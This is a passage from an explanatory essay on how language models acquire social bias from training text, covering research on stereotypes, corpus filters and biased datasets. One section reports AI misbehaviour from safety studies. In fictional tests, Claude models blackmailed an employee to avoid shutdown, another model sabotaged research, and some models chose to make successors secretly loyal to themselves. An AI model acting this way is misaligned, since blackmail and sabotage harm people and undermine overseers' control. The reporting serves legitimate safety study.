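counting words as neighbours if they lay within forty words of each other. In the Italian example, ΔPMI is positive if "Italy" keeps company with "lazy" more than with "diligent", given how common each word is. The team then asked whether the pairs with a higher ΔPMI were also the pairs on which the model leaned more towards the stereotype. They adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, since a model might prefer a sentence merely because its words are common.

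Before training there was no such correlation. From step 2,000 onwards it was consistently significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both collections of sentences, and positive for most types of bias. OLMo 2 reaches step 2,000 about a thousandth of the way through pretraining. Its overall bias score was still only 47.7 percent at that point, so the model had begun to follow the corpus before it favoured stereotypes on average.

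Later training changed little. The OLMo 2 model's CrowS-Pairs score was again 59.7 percent after post-training. To check whether the bias still worked the same way inside the model, the team scrambled its internal representation of the group word, which disrupted the preference for the stereotype, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the preference back. States copied from the pretrained model restored it in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own states did, and the same was true in the other direction. The team ran this experiment only on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading assistants. The tests also measure sentence probabilities, and an assistant may avoid a stereotype in its answers even if the stereotype still affects those probabilities.

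### Changing the seed and the text

A model's bias could depend on chance as well as on its corpus. A number called a seed determines the model's random starting values and the random order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. All ten followed a similar course, and their final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent.

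Scores for particular types of bias varied much more. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, although that category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by just 14 pairs. Because all ten models learned from the same text, the social-reflection account explains what they had in common but not these differences.

The team also compared 25 models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different recipe of text. Some recipes left out a source, such as the discussion site Reddit, and others kept only pages that an automatic filter rated highly. The table shows bias scores, in percent, before and after some of these changes. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM are large text collections, and FLAN is a set of tasks with instructions and answers.

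| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.2 → 56.3 | 61.0 → 60.4 |
| Dolma without computer code | 56.2 → 57.1 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Dolma without FLAN | 56.2 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 61.4 |
| Top 10 percent of Falcon+CC by quality | 56.1 → 59.8 | 61.7 → 63.7 |
| Top 10 percent of DCLM by quality | 59.2 → 57.3 | 61.9 → 62.9 |
| Top 3 percent of DCLM by an educational filter | 59.2 → 52.0 | 61.9 → 60.0 |

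Removing Reddit barely changed the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing computer code, which presumably contains few stereotypes, moved the CrowS-Pairs score more than removing Reddit did. This suggests that many of the differences are noise. The team tested only one existing model per recipe, and changing only the random seed had produced a spread of almost four points in the smaller Pythia models.

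The educational filter is the clearest exception. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, which is more than the spread between seeds, so the choice of text probably mattered there. On StereoSet, though, it lowered the score by only two points.

Leaving out Reddit had only a small effect, which suggests that most of a model's prejudice doesn't come from a few notorious websites. A plausible explanation is that the same associations also appear in news, fiction and reference works, in politer language. All 25 models scored above 59 percent on StereoSet. But the sentence tests may also be too crude to detect Reddit's contribution.

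### What the correlation shows about cause

The model's preferences match ΔPMI, so they pass the test that bias should track the corpus. This is better evidence than most correlations because some rival explanations do not fit the timing. People assembled the corpus before training the model, so the model cannot have influenced it. Human raters cannot have introduced the pattern, since it appeared long before post-training. If the correlation came from the wording of the test sentences or the design of the network, it should have been there before the first training step.

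A significant correlation between co-occurrence and bias does not show that a particular co-occurrence caused a particular bias, or that co-occurrence explains most of a model's bias. "Nurse" and "she" may both occur often near "ward", "caring" and "patients", and a model could connect them through those shared words. Deleting every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she" might then leave much of the bias in place. Yahia and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture.

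A direct test of cause would compare two corpora that differ in only one association. The 25 recipes do not provide this test, because removing a whole source changes thousands of associations at once, along with the topics and style of the text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) addresses a related problem by proposing a method for tracing the bias in word vectors to its sources. Experiments that restore a model's internal states establish causes only inside the model. They show which states carry a bias, but not which text it came from.

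### One model in ten languages

Prompting the same model in different languages is another way to separate the effects of text from those of engineering. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, May 2026), a study written mostly by staff of the AI-testing firm Giskard, 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as playing chess or applying for food stamps. Native speakers translated the prompts. Other models then recorded which traits the writing model had added, such as being a woman or owning a home.

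The team measured each association by its "lift", which is the probability of a trait given the fixed characteristic, divided by the trait's overall probability. This is PMI without the logarithm, so a lift of 4 corresponds to a PMI of 2. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, and every model produced some that did. In 12 of the 23 models, for example, Jewish characters were at least twice as likely as characters in general to work in business, finance or law.

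Many harmful associations depended on the language. When a model produced one, about half the time it did so in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The stories linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the team associates with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many stereotypes, although Dutch is a Germanic language and the other two are Romance languages. A few associations, such as that between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

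This pattern is evidence for a social source. A fault in a model's architecture or training objective would be present in every language, so it is hard to see how it could produce one region's stereotypes in Italian and another's in Hindi. Text written by people in different societies would produce that difference. The amount of text is a less promising explanation, because the team found no clear relationship between the size of a language's training corpus and the number of harmful associations. The way software splits a language into tokens might make a model less fluent, but it would not give the model information about which minority Italians look down on.

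The models also resembled each other. None of the 23 had a distribution of harmful associations across languages that differed significantly from the average. The analysis overstates this resemblance because it kept only associations that at least two models produced. The models are also not independent of each other, since their developers probably trained them on much of the same web text.

Le Jeune and colleagues also predicted that, if models absorb local attitudes, prompts in a given language should produce fewer harmful associations about the majority groups among its speakers and more about the minorities. Most of the significant results matched this prediction, but Christians attracted more harmful associations in the seven languages where the team had classed them as a majority. The team suggests that models may associate "Christian" in an English prompt with working-class Latin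 American immigrants. This explanation could be true, but the team proposed it after seeing the result.

The prompt's language also changes where a story takes place and who is in it, so the models may be responding to the setting more than to the language. Either way, they must have learned the connection between place and stereotype somewhere. Le Jeune and colleagues did not measure the same associations in each language's training text, and they decline to draw causal conclusions. A model could learn to write the same story linking rural life to illiteracy from text that shows contempt for villagers or from accurate reporting about schools.

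## How do idealisation and fear pass from text into models?

Most bias tests look for hostility, but people also stereotype groups by praising, pitying or envying them. Messina's version of the projection account covers idealisation and envy as well as hatred, so testing it requires a way to tell these feelings apart in text.

### Warmth and competence

In 2002, social psychologists Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. It places groups on two scales, warmth and competence. Warmth is the degree to which people think a group means them well. Competence is how capable they think the group is of acting on its intentions. Each combination goes with a different emotion. The examples below are American stereotypes, not facts about the groups.

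| Warmth | Competence | Emotion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration | One's own group, close allies, the middle class |
| High | Low | Pity | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives |
| Low | High | Envy | Rich people, Jews, Asians, career women |
| Low | Low | Contempt | Welfare recipients |

The model also predicts that people will see a group as competent if it has high status, and as warm if it does not compete with them. Fiske and colleagues think mixed stereotypes are common because they are useful to dominant groups, who can justify a subordinate group's position by calling it kind but incapable, and their resentment of a successful group by calling it capable but cold. Defenders of American slavery and European colonialism, for example, described non-White people as warm, simple folk who needed guidance.

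This theory competes with the projection account because it explains envy without assuming that people have disowned a feeling. It holds that people envy a group because the group is doing well at their expense. A psychoanalyst could reply that the coldness people see in the group is their own hostility. Ratings of warmth and competence fit both explanations.

The emotions matter because they go with different behaviour. According to *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021), people often both attack and neglect groups they hold in contempt, while they may help envied groups in peacetime but target them during social unrest. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss a text that calls a group clever and rich.

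To apply the theory to a language model, let ΔW be the average warmth of the characters it writes from one group minus the average warmth of its other characters, and let ΔC be the same difference in competence. The envious pattern is ΔC > 0 and ΔW < 0, and the pitying pattern is the reverse. If both are positive, the model idealises the group. The comparison with other characters is necessary because chatbots describe almost everybody kindly.

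*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) looked for the same trade-off in six models' ratings of 34 regional identities. It ranked the regions by warmth and by competence and compared the two orders with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a region's two ranks and n is the number of regions. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. All six correlations were negative, from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but the last were statistically significant. If the models simply liked some regions and disliked others, the correlations would have been positive.

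### Praise that stereotypes

Psychologists call people's tendency to rate women in general favourably the "women are wonderful" effect. These ratings are mainly for warmth and much less for competence, so they do little to help a woman applying for an engineering job. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports a version of this effect in how models assign blame.

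In 2023 Myra Cheng and colleagues looked for flattering stereotypes by asking models to describe imaginary people and picking out the words that distinguished one group from another. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) builds on that work. The words that distinguished Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "unapologetically". Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", Hispanic women as "vibrant" and "warm", and White women as "blonde", "slender" and fond of yoga.

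Few of these words are insults, but a writer who keeps calling Black women resilient assumes they have a lot to endure, and is less likely to portray them as shy or bored. The lists contain only the words that differ most between groups, so they make a typical description look more stereotyped than it is.

Developers' safeguards seem to catch praise less often than insults. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested models with fill-in-the-blank sentences that invited either a negative or a positive association with a group. On race, the models refused 13.6 percent of the negative prompts and 3.4 percent of the positive ones. They refused to link Chamars, a caste that others have long treated as untouchable, with "polluted" 8.7 percent of the time, but refused to link Brahmins, the priestly caste, with "pure" only 1 percent of the time. Both associations belong to the same hierarchy. For social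 class and language, the refusal rates for praise and insults differed by no more than one percentage point.

### Jewish names and envy

The clearest example of the envious pattern is in *From Myth to Model*, a 2026 study in *American Psychologist* by the Israeli researchers Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead. According to the Times of Israel article *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the researchers had ChatGPT-4 Turbo invent 252 names for Americans aged 18 to 80, half of them Jewish, and write a 100-word biography for each. They then deleted the names and any reference to religion, and asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 378 people to rate the characters.

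The characters who had started with Jewish names were rated as more intelligent, confident and efficient, and also as more privileged and dominant, but less friendly, warm and likeable. Deleting the names was a good precaution, because a rater who saw "Ethan Katz" might have applied their own stereotype. People who read only the biographies without names noticed the same pattern, so the difference must lie in what ChatGPT wrote.

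Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) quotes from two of the biographies. Zachary Oppenheimer, 52, is a sharp-minded financial analyst who struggles with the personal costs of success. Curtis Stewart, also 52, is stubborn and cynical, but he brings history to life and people rely on his support.

The characters' jobs may explain part of the gaps in perceived competence and warmth. In *StereoTales*, about half the models disproportionately put Jewish characters in business, finance or law, and raters may find any financial analyst more competent and colder than a history teacher. If American Jews are more likely than other Americans to hold such jobs, some of the competence gap would reflect real employment patterns. The warmth gap is harder to defend as factual, because labour statistics don't measure warmth. Comparing characters with the same job would show how much of each gap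 remains.

The researchers also asked models which fictional characters fitted each profile. For the "Jewish" profile, the models chose Walter White, Michael Corleone and Sherlock Holmes. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that they chose characters such as Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson for the other profile. The researchers then told three models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with the traits of the first set of characters. All three named Jews. This step is weak evidence, because a model with no antisemitic bias should give the same answer if its training data covered the history of antisemitism.

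Gutman and Gilead attribute the pattern to human text and connect it with envy. The attribution to human text is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the model's training data, but it is very plausible because the stereotype is centuries older than the model. The connection with envy is less certain. The biographies have the profile that people tend to envy, but this does not show that the people who wrote the training text felt envy.

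### An idealised society

Models also idealise people in general. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had eight models invent characters and then hold group conversations in those roles. The table compares, in percent, the characters' occupations with the world's workforce and with how often Google Books mentions each kind of job. "Elementary" jobs are unskilled ones, such as cleaning.

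| Occupation | World's workers | Mentions in books | Models' characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4 | 52.2 | 26.6 to 62.2 |
| Managers | 3.5 | 13.6 | up to 13.5 |
| Elementary, farm, forestry and fishery workers | 40.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 6.4 |

The models' characters resemble people in books much more than real people. Google Books is only a stand-in for the models' training data, and the global workforce is a harsh standard for models that learned mostly from English. Still, the difference in farm and elementary work is very large. Writers may prefer lawyers and doctors because they admire them, because they know more of them, or because it is easier to build a plot around a courtroom than a warehouse.

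The conversations were idealised too, with a more cheerful tone and fewer words of disagreement than human chats. This probably has a different source, since people argue a great deal online. Bian and colleagues examined two collections of ratings that developers use in post-training, and found that the answers people preferred were more positive in tone than the ones they rejected. The models that reason at length before answering, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less cheerful than the rest. Bian and colleagues describe their evidence on causes as correlational, and they did not test it by retraining a model on gloomier ratings.

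### Fear of Muslims

In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou showed that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, strongly associated Muslims with violence. They had the model finish sentences such as "Two Muslims walked into a", and most of the endings were violent. Violent endings were much rarer when the sentence named another religious group. GPT-3 had not yet gone through post-training, so the association most likely came from its training text, which would have included years of news about terrorism and war.

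More recent models give a different impression, at least when asked for a description. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, the ten words that most distinguished Middle Eastern men included "hospitality", "faith", "ancient" and "heritage", and none referred to violence. The two results are not directly comparable, because many Middle Eastern people are not Muslim and a request for a description is unlike the opening of a joke. But the contrast fits the refusal rates in *Redirected, Not Removed*. Post-training may have discouraged the frightening stereotype but not the flattering one. The older association could still affect a model's decisions without appearing in its descriptions.

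### Fear of AI

People have also written a great deal about AI itself, and much of it is fearful. Researchers have tested the effect of this writing by changing the training text and retraining the model from scratch, which they have rarely done for writing about social groups.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other models learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total and took the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

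The team then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The second option is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The team held out the other 1,503, so no document was written to match them.

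The table shows the percentage of the time the models chose the misaligned option before and after post-training. The figures after post-training are for models that received no instruction about how to behave.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
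| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples added only in the last 1 percent | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions, so adding such examples is a possible remedy. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as frightening text, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent cannot be attributed to removing the frightening text alone.

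The evidence is weaker for bad examples spread throughout training. They raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. A model guessing between the two options would score 50 percent. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the random seed might account for some of the six-point difference. The examples added at the end are much better evidence. They produced a rate of 68 percent on held-out questions, well above guessing, so the model had learned something general about how an AI behaves.

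After all the models went through the same post-training, the one that had seen bad examples throughout unexpectedly did better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 27 percent against 35. The team suggests that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. That may be right, but the models that saw the bad examples late also had a clear idea of bad behaviour, and they remained worse than the ordinary model. The model with good examples became slightly worse, rising from 9 to 13 percent. The team attributes this to post-training data that dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking.

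These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results show more about what the models predict an AI would do than about what they would do with real tools. The type of document also mattered. When the team instead used fiction with kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, the results were much poorer. The stories may have devoted too much text to plot, or models this small may be unable to apply a gentle story's lesson to a decision about deceiving their developers.

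### Anthropic and the blackmail tests

Anthropic has made a similar claim about a much more capable model. In a fictional test scenario, its Claude models read a company's emails and discovered that an employee who was about to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the company's research from May 2026. In a post on X, reproduced in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

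*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more guarded, technical version of this argument. It argues that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and that when the model acted alone with access to email, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. The model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

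As evidence, the team reports that further post-training on a smaller model only slightly reduced the misbehaviour, which suggests that post-training was not causing it. In a related test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team infers that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than other AI characters. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

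This is good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that it came from stories about evil AI. A model could also have learned blackmail from the many novels and news reports about people who use secrets to save themselves. The success of the new stories doesn't identify the source of the problem either. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma also reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, from 22 percent to about 1, yet nobody thinks a lack of such conversations caused the blackmail.

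Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work, or which features a story needs to have an effect. They tested a limited set of scenarios, mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models, and other companies may get different results. They had more success with fiction than Tice and colleagues did, which might be because their models were larger or because their stories spelled out the characters' reasoning. To test the claim about science fiction directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without any science fiction and rerun the blackmail scenario.

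### Projection or learning from stories

Tice's experiment shows that text about AI can change how a model behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI. This differs from ordinary social bias, in which text about violent Muslims, for example, changes what a model writes about other people. Text about treacherous machines describes the model's own role.

Neither study shows projection in the psychoanalytic sense. Other language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote Tice's synthetic documents, and no human author had put a disowned wish for power into them. The documents still changed the choices of the models trained on them. The effect therefore does not require a hidden motive in the writer, although such a motive might help explain why human authors imagined so many power-hungry machines.

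Even there, projection is only one possible explanation. A novelist may have made a robot ambitious by projecting their own ambition onto it, or because an obedient robot would make a dull villain. Some of the text that Tice's filter was designed to remove came from safety researchers, who described scheming AI because they thought it was a real danger and wanted to prevent it.

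## When is biased data a faulty sample, and when a faithful record?

A model can learn a bias from a faulty sample or from data that accurately record an unequal society. A better sample would correct the bias only in the first case, because in the second it would show the same inequality.

Suppose that women are 20 percent of a country's engineers but only 5 percent of the engineers in a dataset. The standard repair is reweighting, which counts some records more heavily than others until each group has its real share:

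weight = share of the population / share of the dataset.

Each woman gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each man a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. In a dataset of 1,000 engineers, the 50 women now count as 200 and the 950 men as 800.

Weighting does not add information about women beyond what the 50 in the sample provide. If none of them builds ships, counting each woman four times will still leave the data without a female shipbuilder. Weighting also makes overall estimates less precise. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each record. Here it is about 679, so the 1,000 weighted records give overall estimates about as precise as 679 unweighted ones would.

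The 20 percent figure also has to come from another source, such as a labour survey, which does not show why women's share is that low. Universities may have turned women away, or fewer women may have wanted the job, perhaps because of what they had heard about it. Suppose the share would have been 35 percent without unfair exclusion. A developer could not find that number in the engineers' records, because the excluded women never became engineers. The developer could still weight the data to 35 percent, or to 50, but would then be choosing a goal rather than correcting a measurement. Bano and Zowghi (2026) similarly object that rebalancing often treats bias as a property of the model when much of it originates elsewhere. The data-fault account explains the difference between 5 and 20 percent, but not the difference between 20 and 35.

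### Too few faces

The best-known case of under-representation, now historical, comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

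Older test collections would have hidden a high error rate for darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they were only 4.4 percent of the subjects, so a program that misclassified a third of them would have lost only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

The companies did not disclose their training data, so under-representation can only be inferred. Poor photographs could also have explained the errors, since pose and lighting varied more in the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and consistent, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

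The results for Face++ are harder to explain. It misclassified 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women but only 0.7 percent of darker-skinned men, and a shortage of dark faces should have raised both error rates. Perhaps the program tended to answer "male" when the evidence was unclear, which would produce errors for women but not for men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may also be associated with facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data.

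In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit and found that all three companies had released new versions, which made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. We would expect such quick improvement if the data were at fault, because more varied pictures can fix the problem without any change in society. Better design could also have produced the improvement.

### Spending in place of illness

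A dataset can include everybody and still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. The team compared the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients with their medical records. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

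The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

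They tested the software for calibration, which means that people with the same score should have the same average outcome whatever their race. If R is the score and Y the outcome, then an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but clearly different levels of illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The spending records were accurate and the predictions of spending were fair, but the health systems needed to know who was ill. Reweighting would not have helped, since extra records of Black patients would only have made the model predict more precisely that they would have lower spending than equally ill White patients.

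The team then trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different target.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk 3 percent |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent |

The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to train the model on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent. The records had accurately reflected unequal care, but they were a faulty measure of illness.

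### Arrests in place of crimes

Criminal justice has a similar problem that is harder to fix. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. Critics replied that the Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, which help predict reoffending.

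In these data, though, "reoffending" means being arrested again. Leaving aside wrongful arrests,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence).

Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 40 percent of the offenders in one and 20 percent in the other. The arrest rates are then 4 and 2 percent. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they offend no more often. The arrest rate alone cannot show whether it is high because more people offend or because police catch a larger share of offenders.

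Obermeyer's team could check spending against diagnoses and laboratory tests, but courts have no comparable second record. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) note that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. They use this gap to challenge the common complaint that fairness rules make predictions less accurate. If developers measure accuracy against biased arrest records, a fairer model can score lower even if it is no worse at predicting crime.

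That is a good argument against trusting the usual accuracy figures, but it does not establish the true ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but the same lack of data prevents anyone from showing that the rates are equal. Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of fairness since 2016, but none can supply the missing record of crimes. Courts and parole boards across the United States still use risk-prediction tools.

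### Who writes the web

A labour survey gives the share of women among engineers, but no census covers everything people have written. Researchers can still find out where the text in a corpus comes from.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned-up snapshot of the web from April 2019 with 156 billion tokens. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 percent were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is an imperfect guide to where the author is, because a Nigerian newspaper can rent space on an American server, but the differences are very large.

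C4 was designed to be in English, so its makers discarded any page that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. It also contains text unlike ordinary conversation. The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent search, which includes machine translations of foreign patents.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes who produces and selects the text in other common sources. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and few live in rural areas. OpenAI built GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit that had received at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. In a public reconstruction of that corpus, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Young men's votes and the conventions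 of British and American newsrooms therefore strongly influenced what GPT-2 learned.

The choice of sources can also change how a corpus portrays a group. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. These words were positive 73.2 percent of the time near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent of the time near "Arab". The gap was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points in its New York Times articles, and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model also associated Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. The experiment with Reddit suggested that removing a single source may barely change a model's average bias, but in this case the bias attributed to society comes from some publications more than others.

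### What the filters remove

Developers usually remove spam, pornography and bad writing from web pages before training on them, which means they have to define bad writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and counted text as high quality if it resembled the Wikipedia, book and Reddit-linked text.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. The filter had no information about where a school was, so it must have been responding to subject and style. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered an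 opinion piece's score by about five points. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes.

C4's makers also used a cruder filter, which dropped every page containing a word on a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people.

More recent corpora have similar problems. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 of them for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its share of documents ranged from 0.18 percent in a lightly filtered corpus to 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to keep the English associated with White Americans than to keep African American Language.

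The writing that survives is often a poor example of African American Language. Deas and colleagues had native speakers read texts from C4. The readers thought that 51 percent of the texts with recognisable features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating Black speech in advertisements. About 12 percent of the C4 documents that software had classified as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this text therefore learns the dialect partly from marketers' imitations of it.

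The overall percentages are uncertain because the software that identified the dialect was unreliable. The readers found the dialect's features in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Many speakers also write in standard English, so even a perfect sample of the web might contain much less of the dialect than a sample of conversation. The evidence that filters make the shortage worse is stronger, because it comes from running them on both kinds of text.

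*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences from the web. A list of sexual words flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. The figures were 76.8 percent for transgender people and 48.5 percent for cisgender (non-transgender) people. These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary text because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Some of the difference between women and men probably arises because so much online pornography is about women. Removing pornography may spare a model some degrading associations, but a word list also catches sex education and memoirs.

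Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The figure is not evidence that filters are wrong nine times out of ten, because there were only two readers and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The disagreement between filters is more informative, since the sexual word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while HateBERT, a model trained to recognise abuse, flagged 0.4 percent. Which groups disappear from a corpus depends heavily on which filter a developer picks, so here the fault in the data results from a design choice.

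### The ages of women and men

Researchers need an independent source of facts to check whether a corpus is wrong about the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses census data to check how online media represent age. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce have not differed clearly in age since 2009, but women were consistently younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites.

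The age gap between women and men in Google Images was sometimes the reverse of the real one. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year studied, but in the images the men were older. Pictures of jobs with higher status and pay were slightly more likely to show older men and younger women.

Text showed a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles. Eight other language models gave similar results. When the team had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in June 2024, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men in the same occupations and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The model also rated older applicants more highly, and age raised men's ratings more than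 women's.

The census comparison is less exact than it looks. No census table gives age by both gender and occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues had to compare whole industries, where the correlation between the images and the census was only 0.13. The text measure may also reflect rank as well as age. "Chairman of the board" is among the oldest and most male roles in GPT-2, and "intern" is among the youngest and most female. If men hold more of the senior posts, the association between men and older age is partly accurate. The team also found that the associations in text partly predict real ages in the census, so online media still reflect some of the facts about age, even though they exaggerate and sometimes reverse them.

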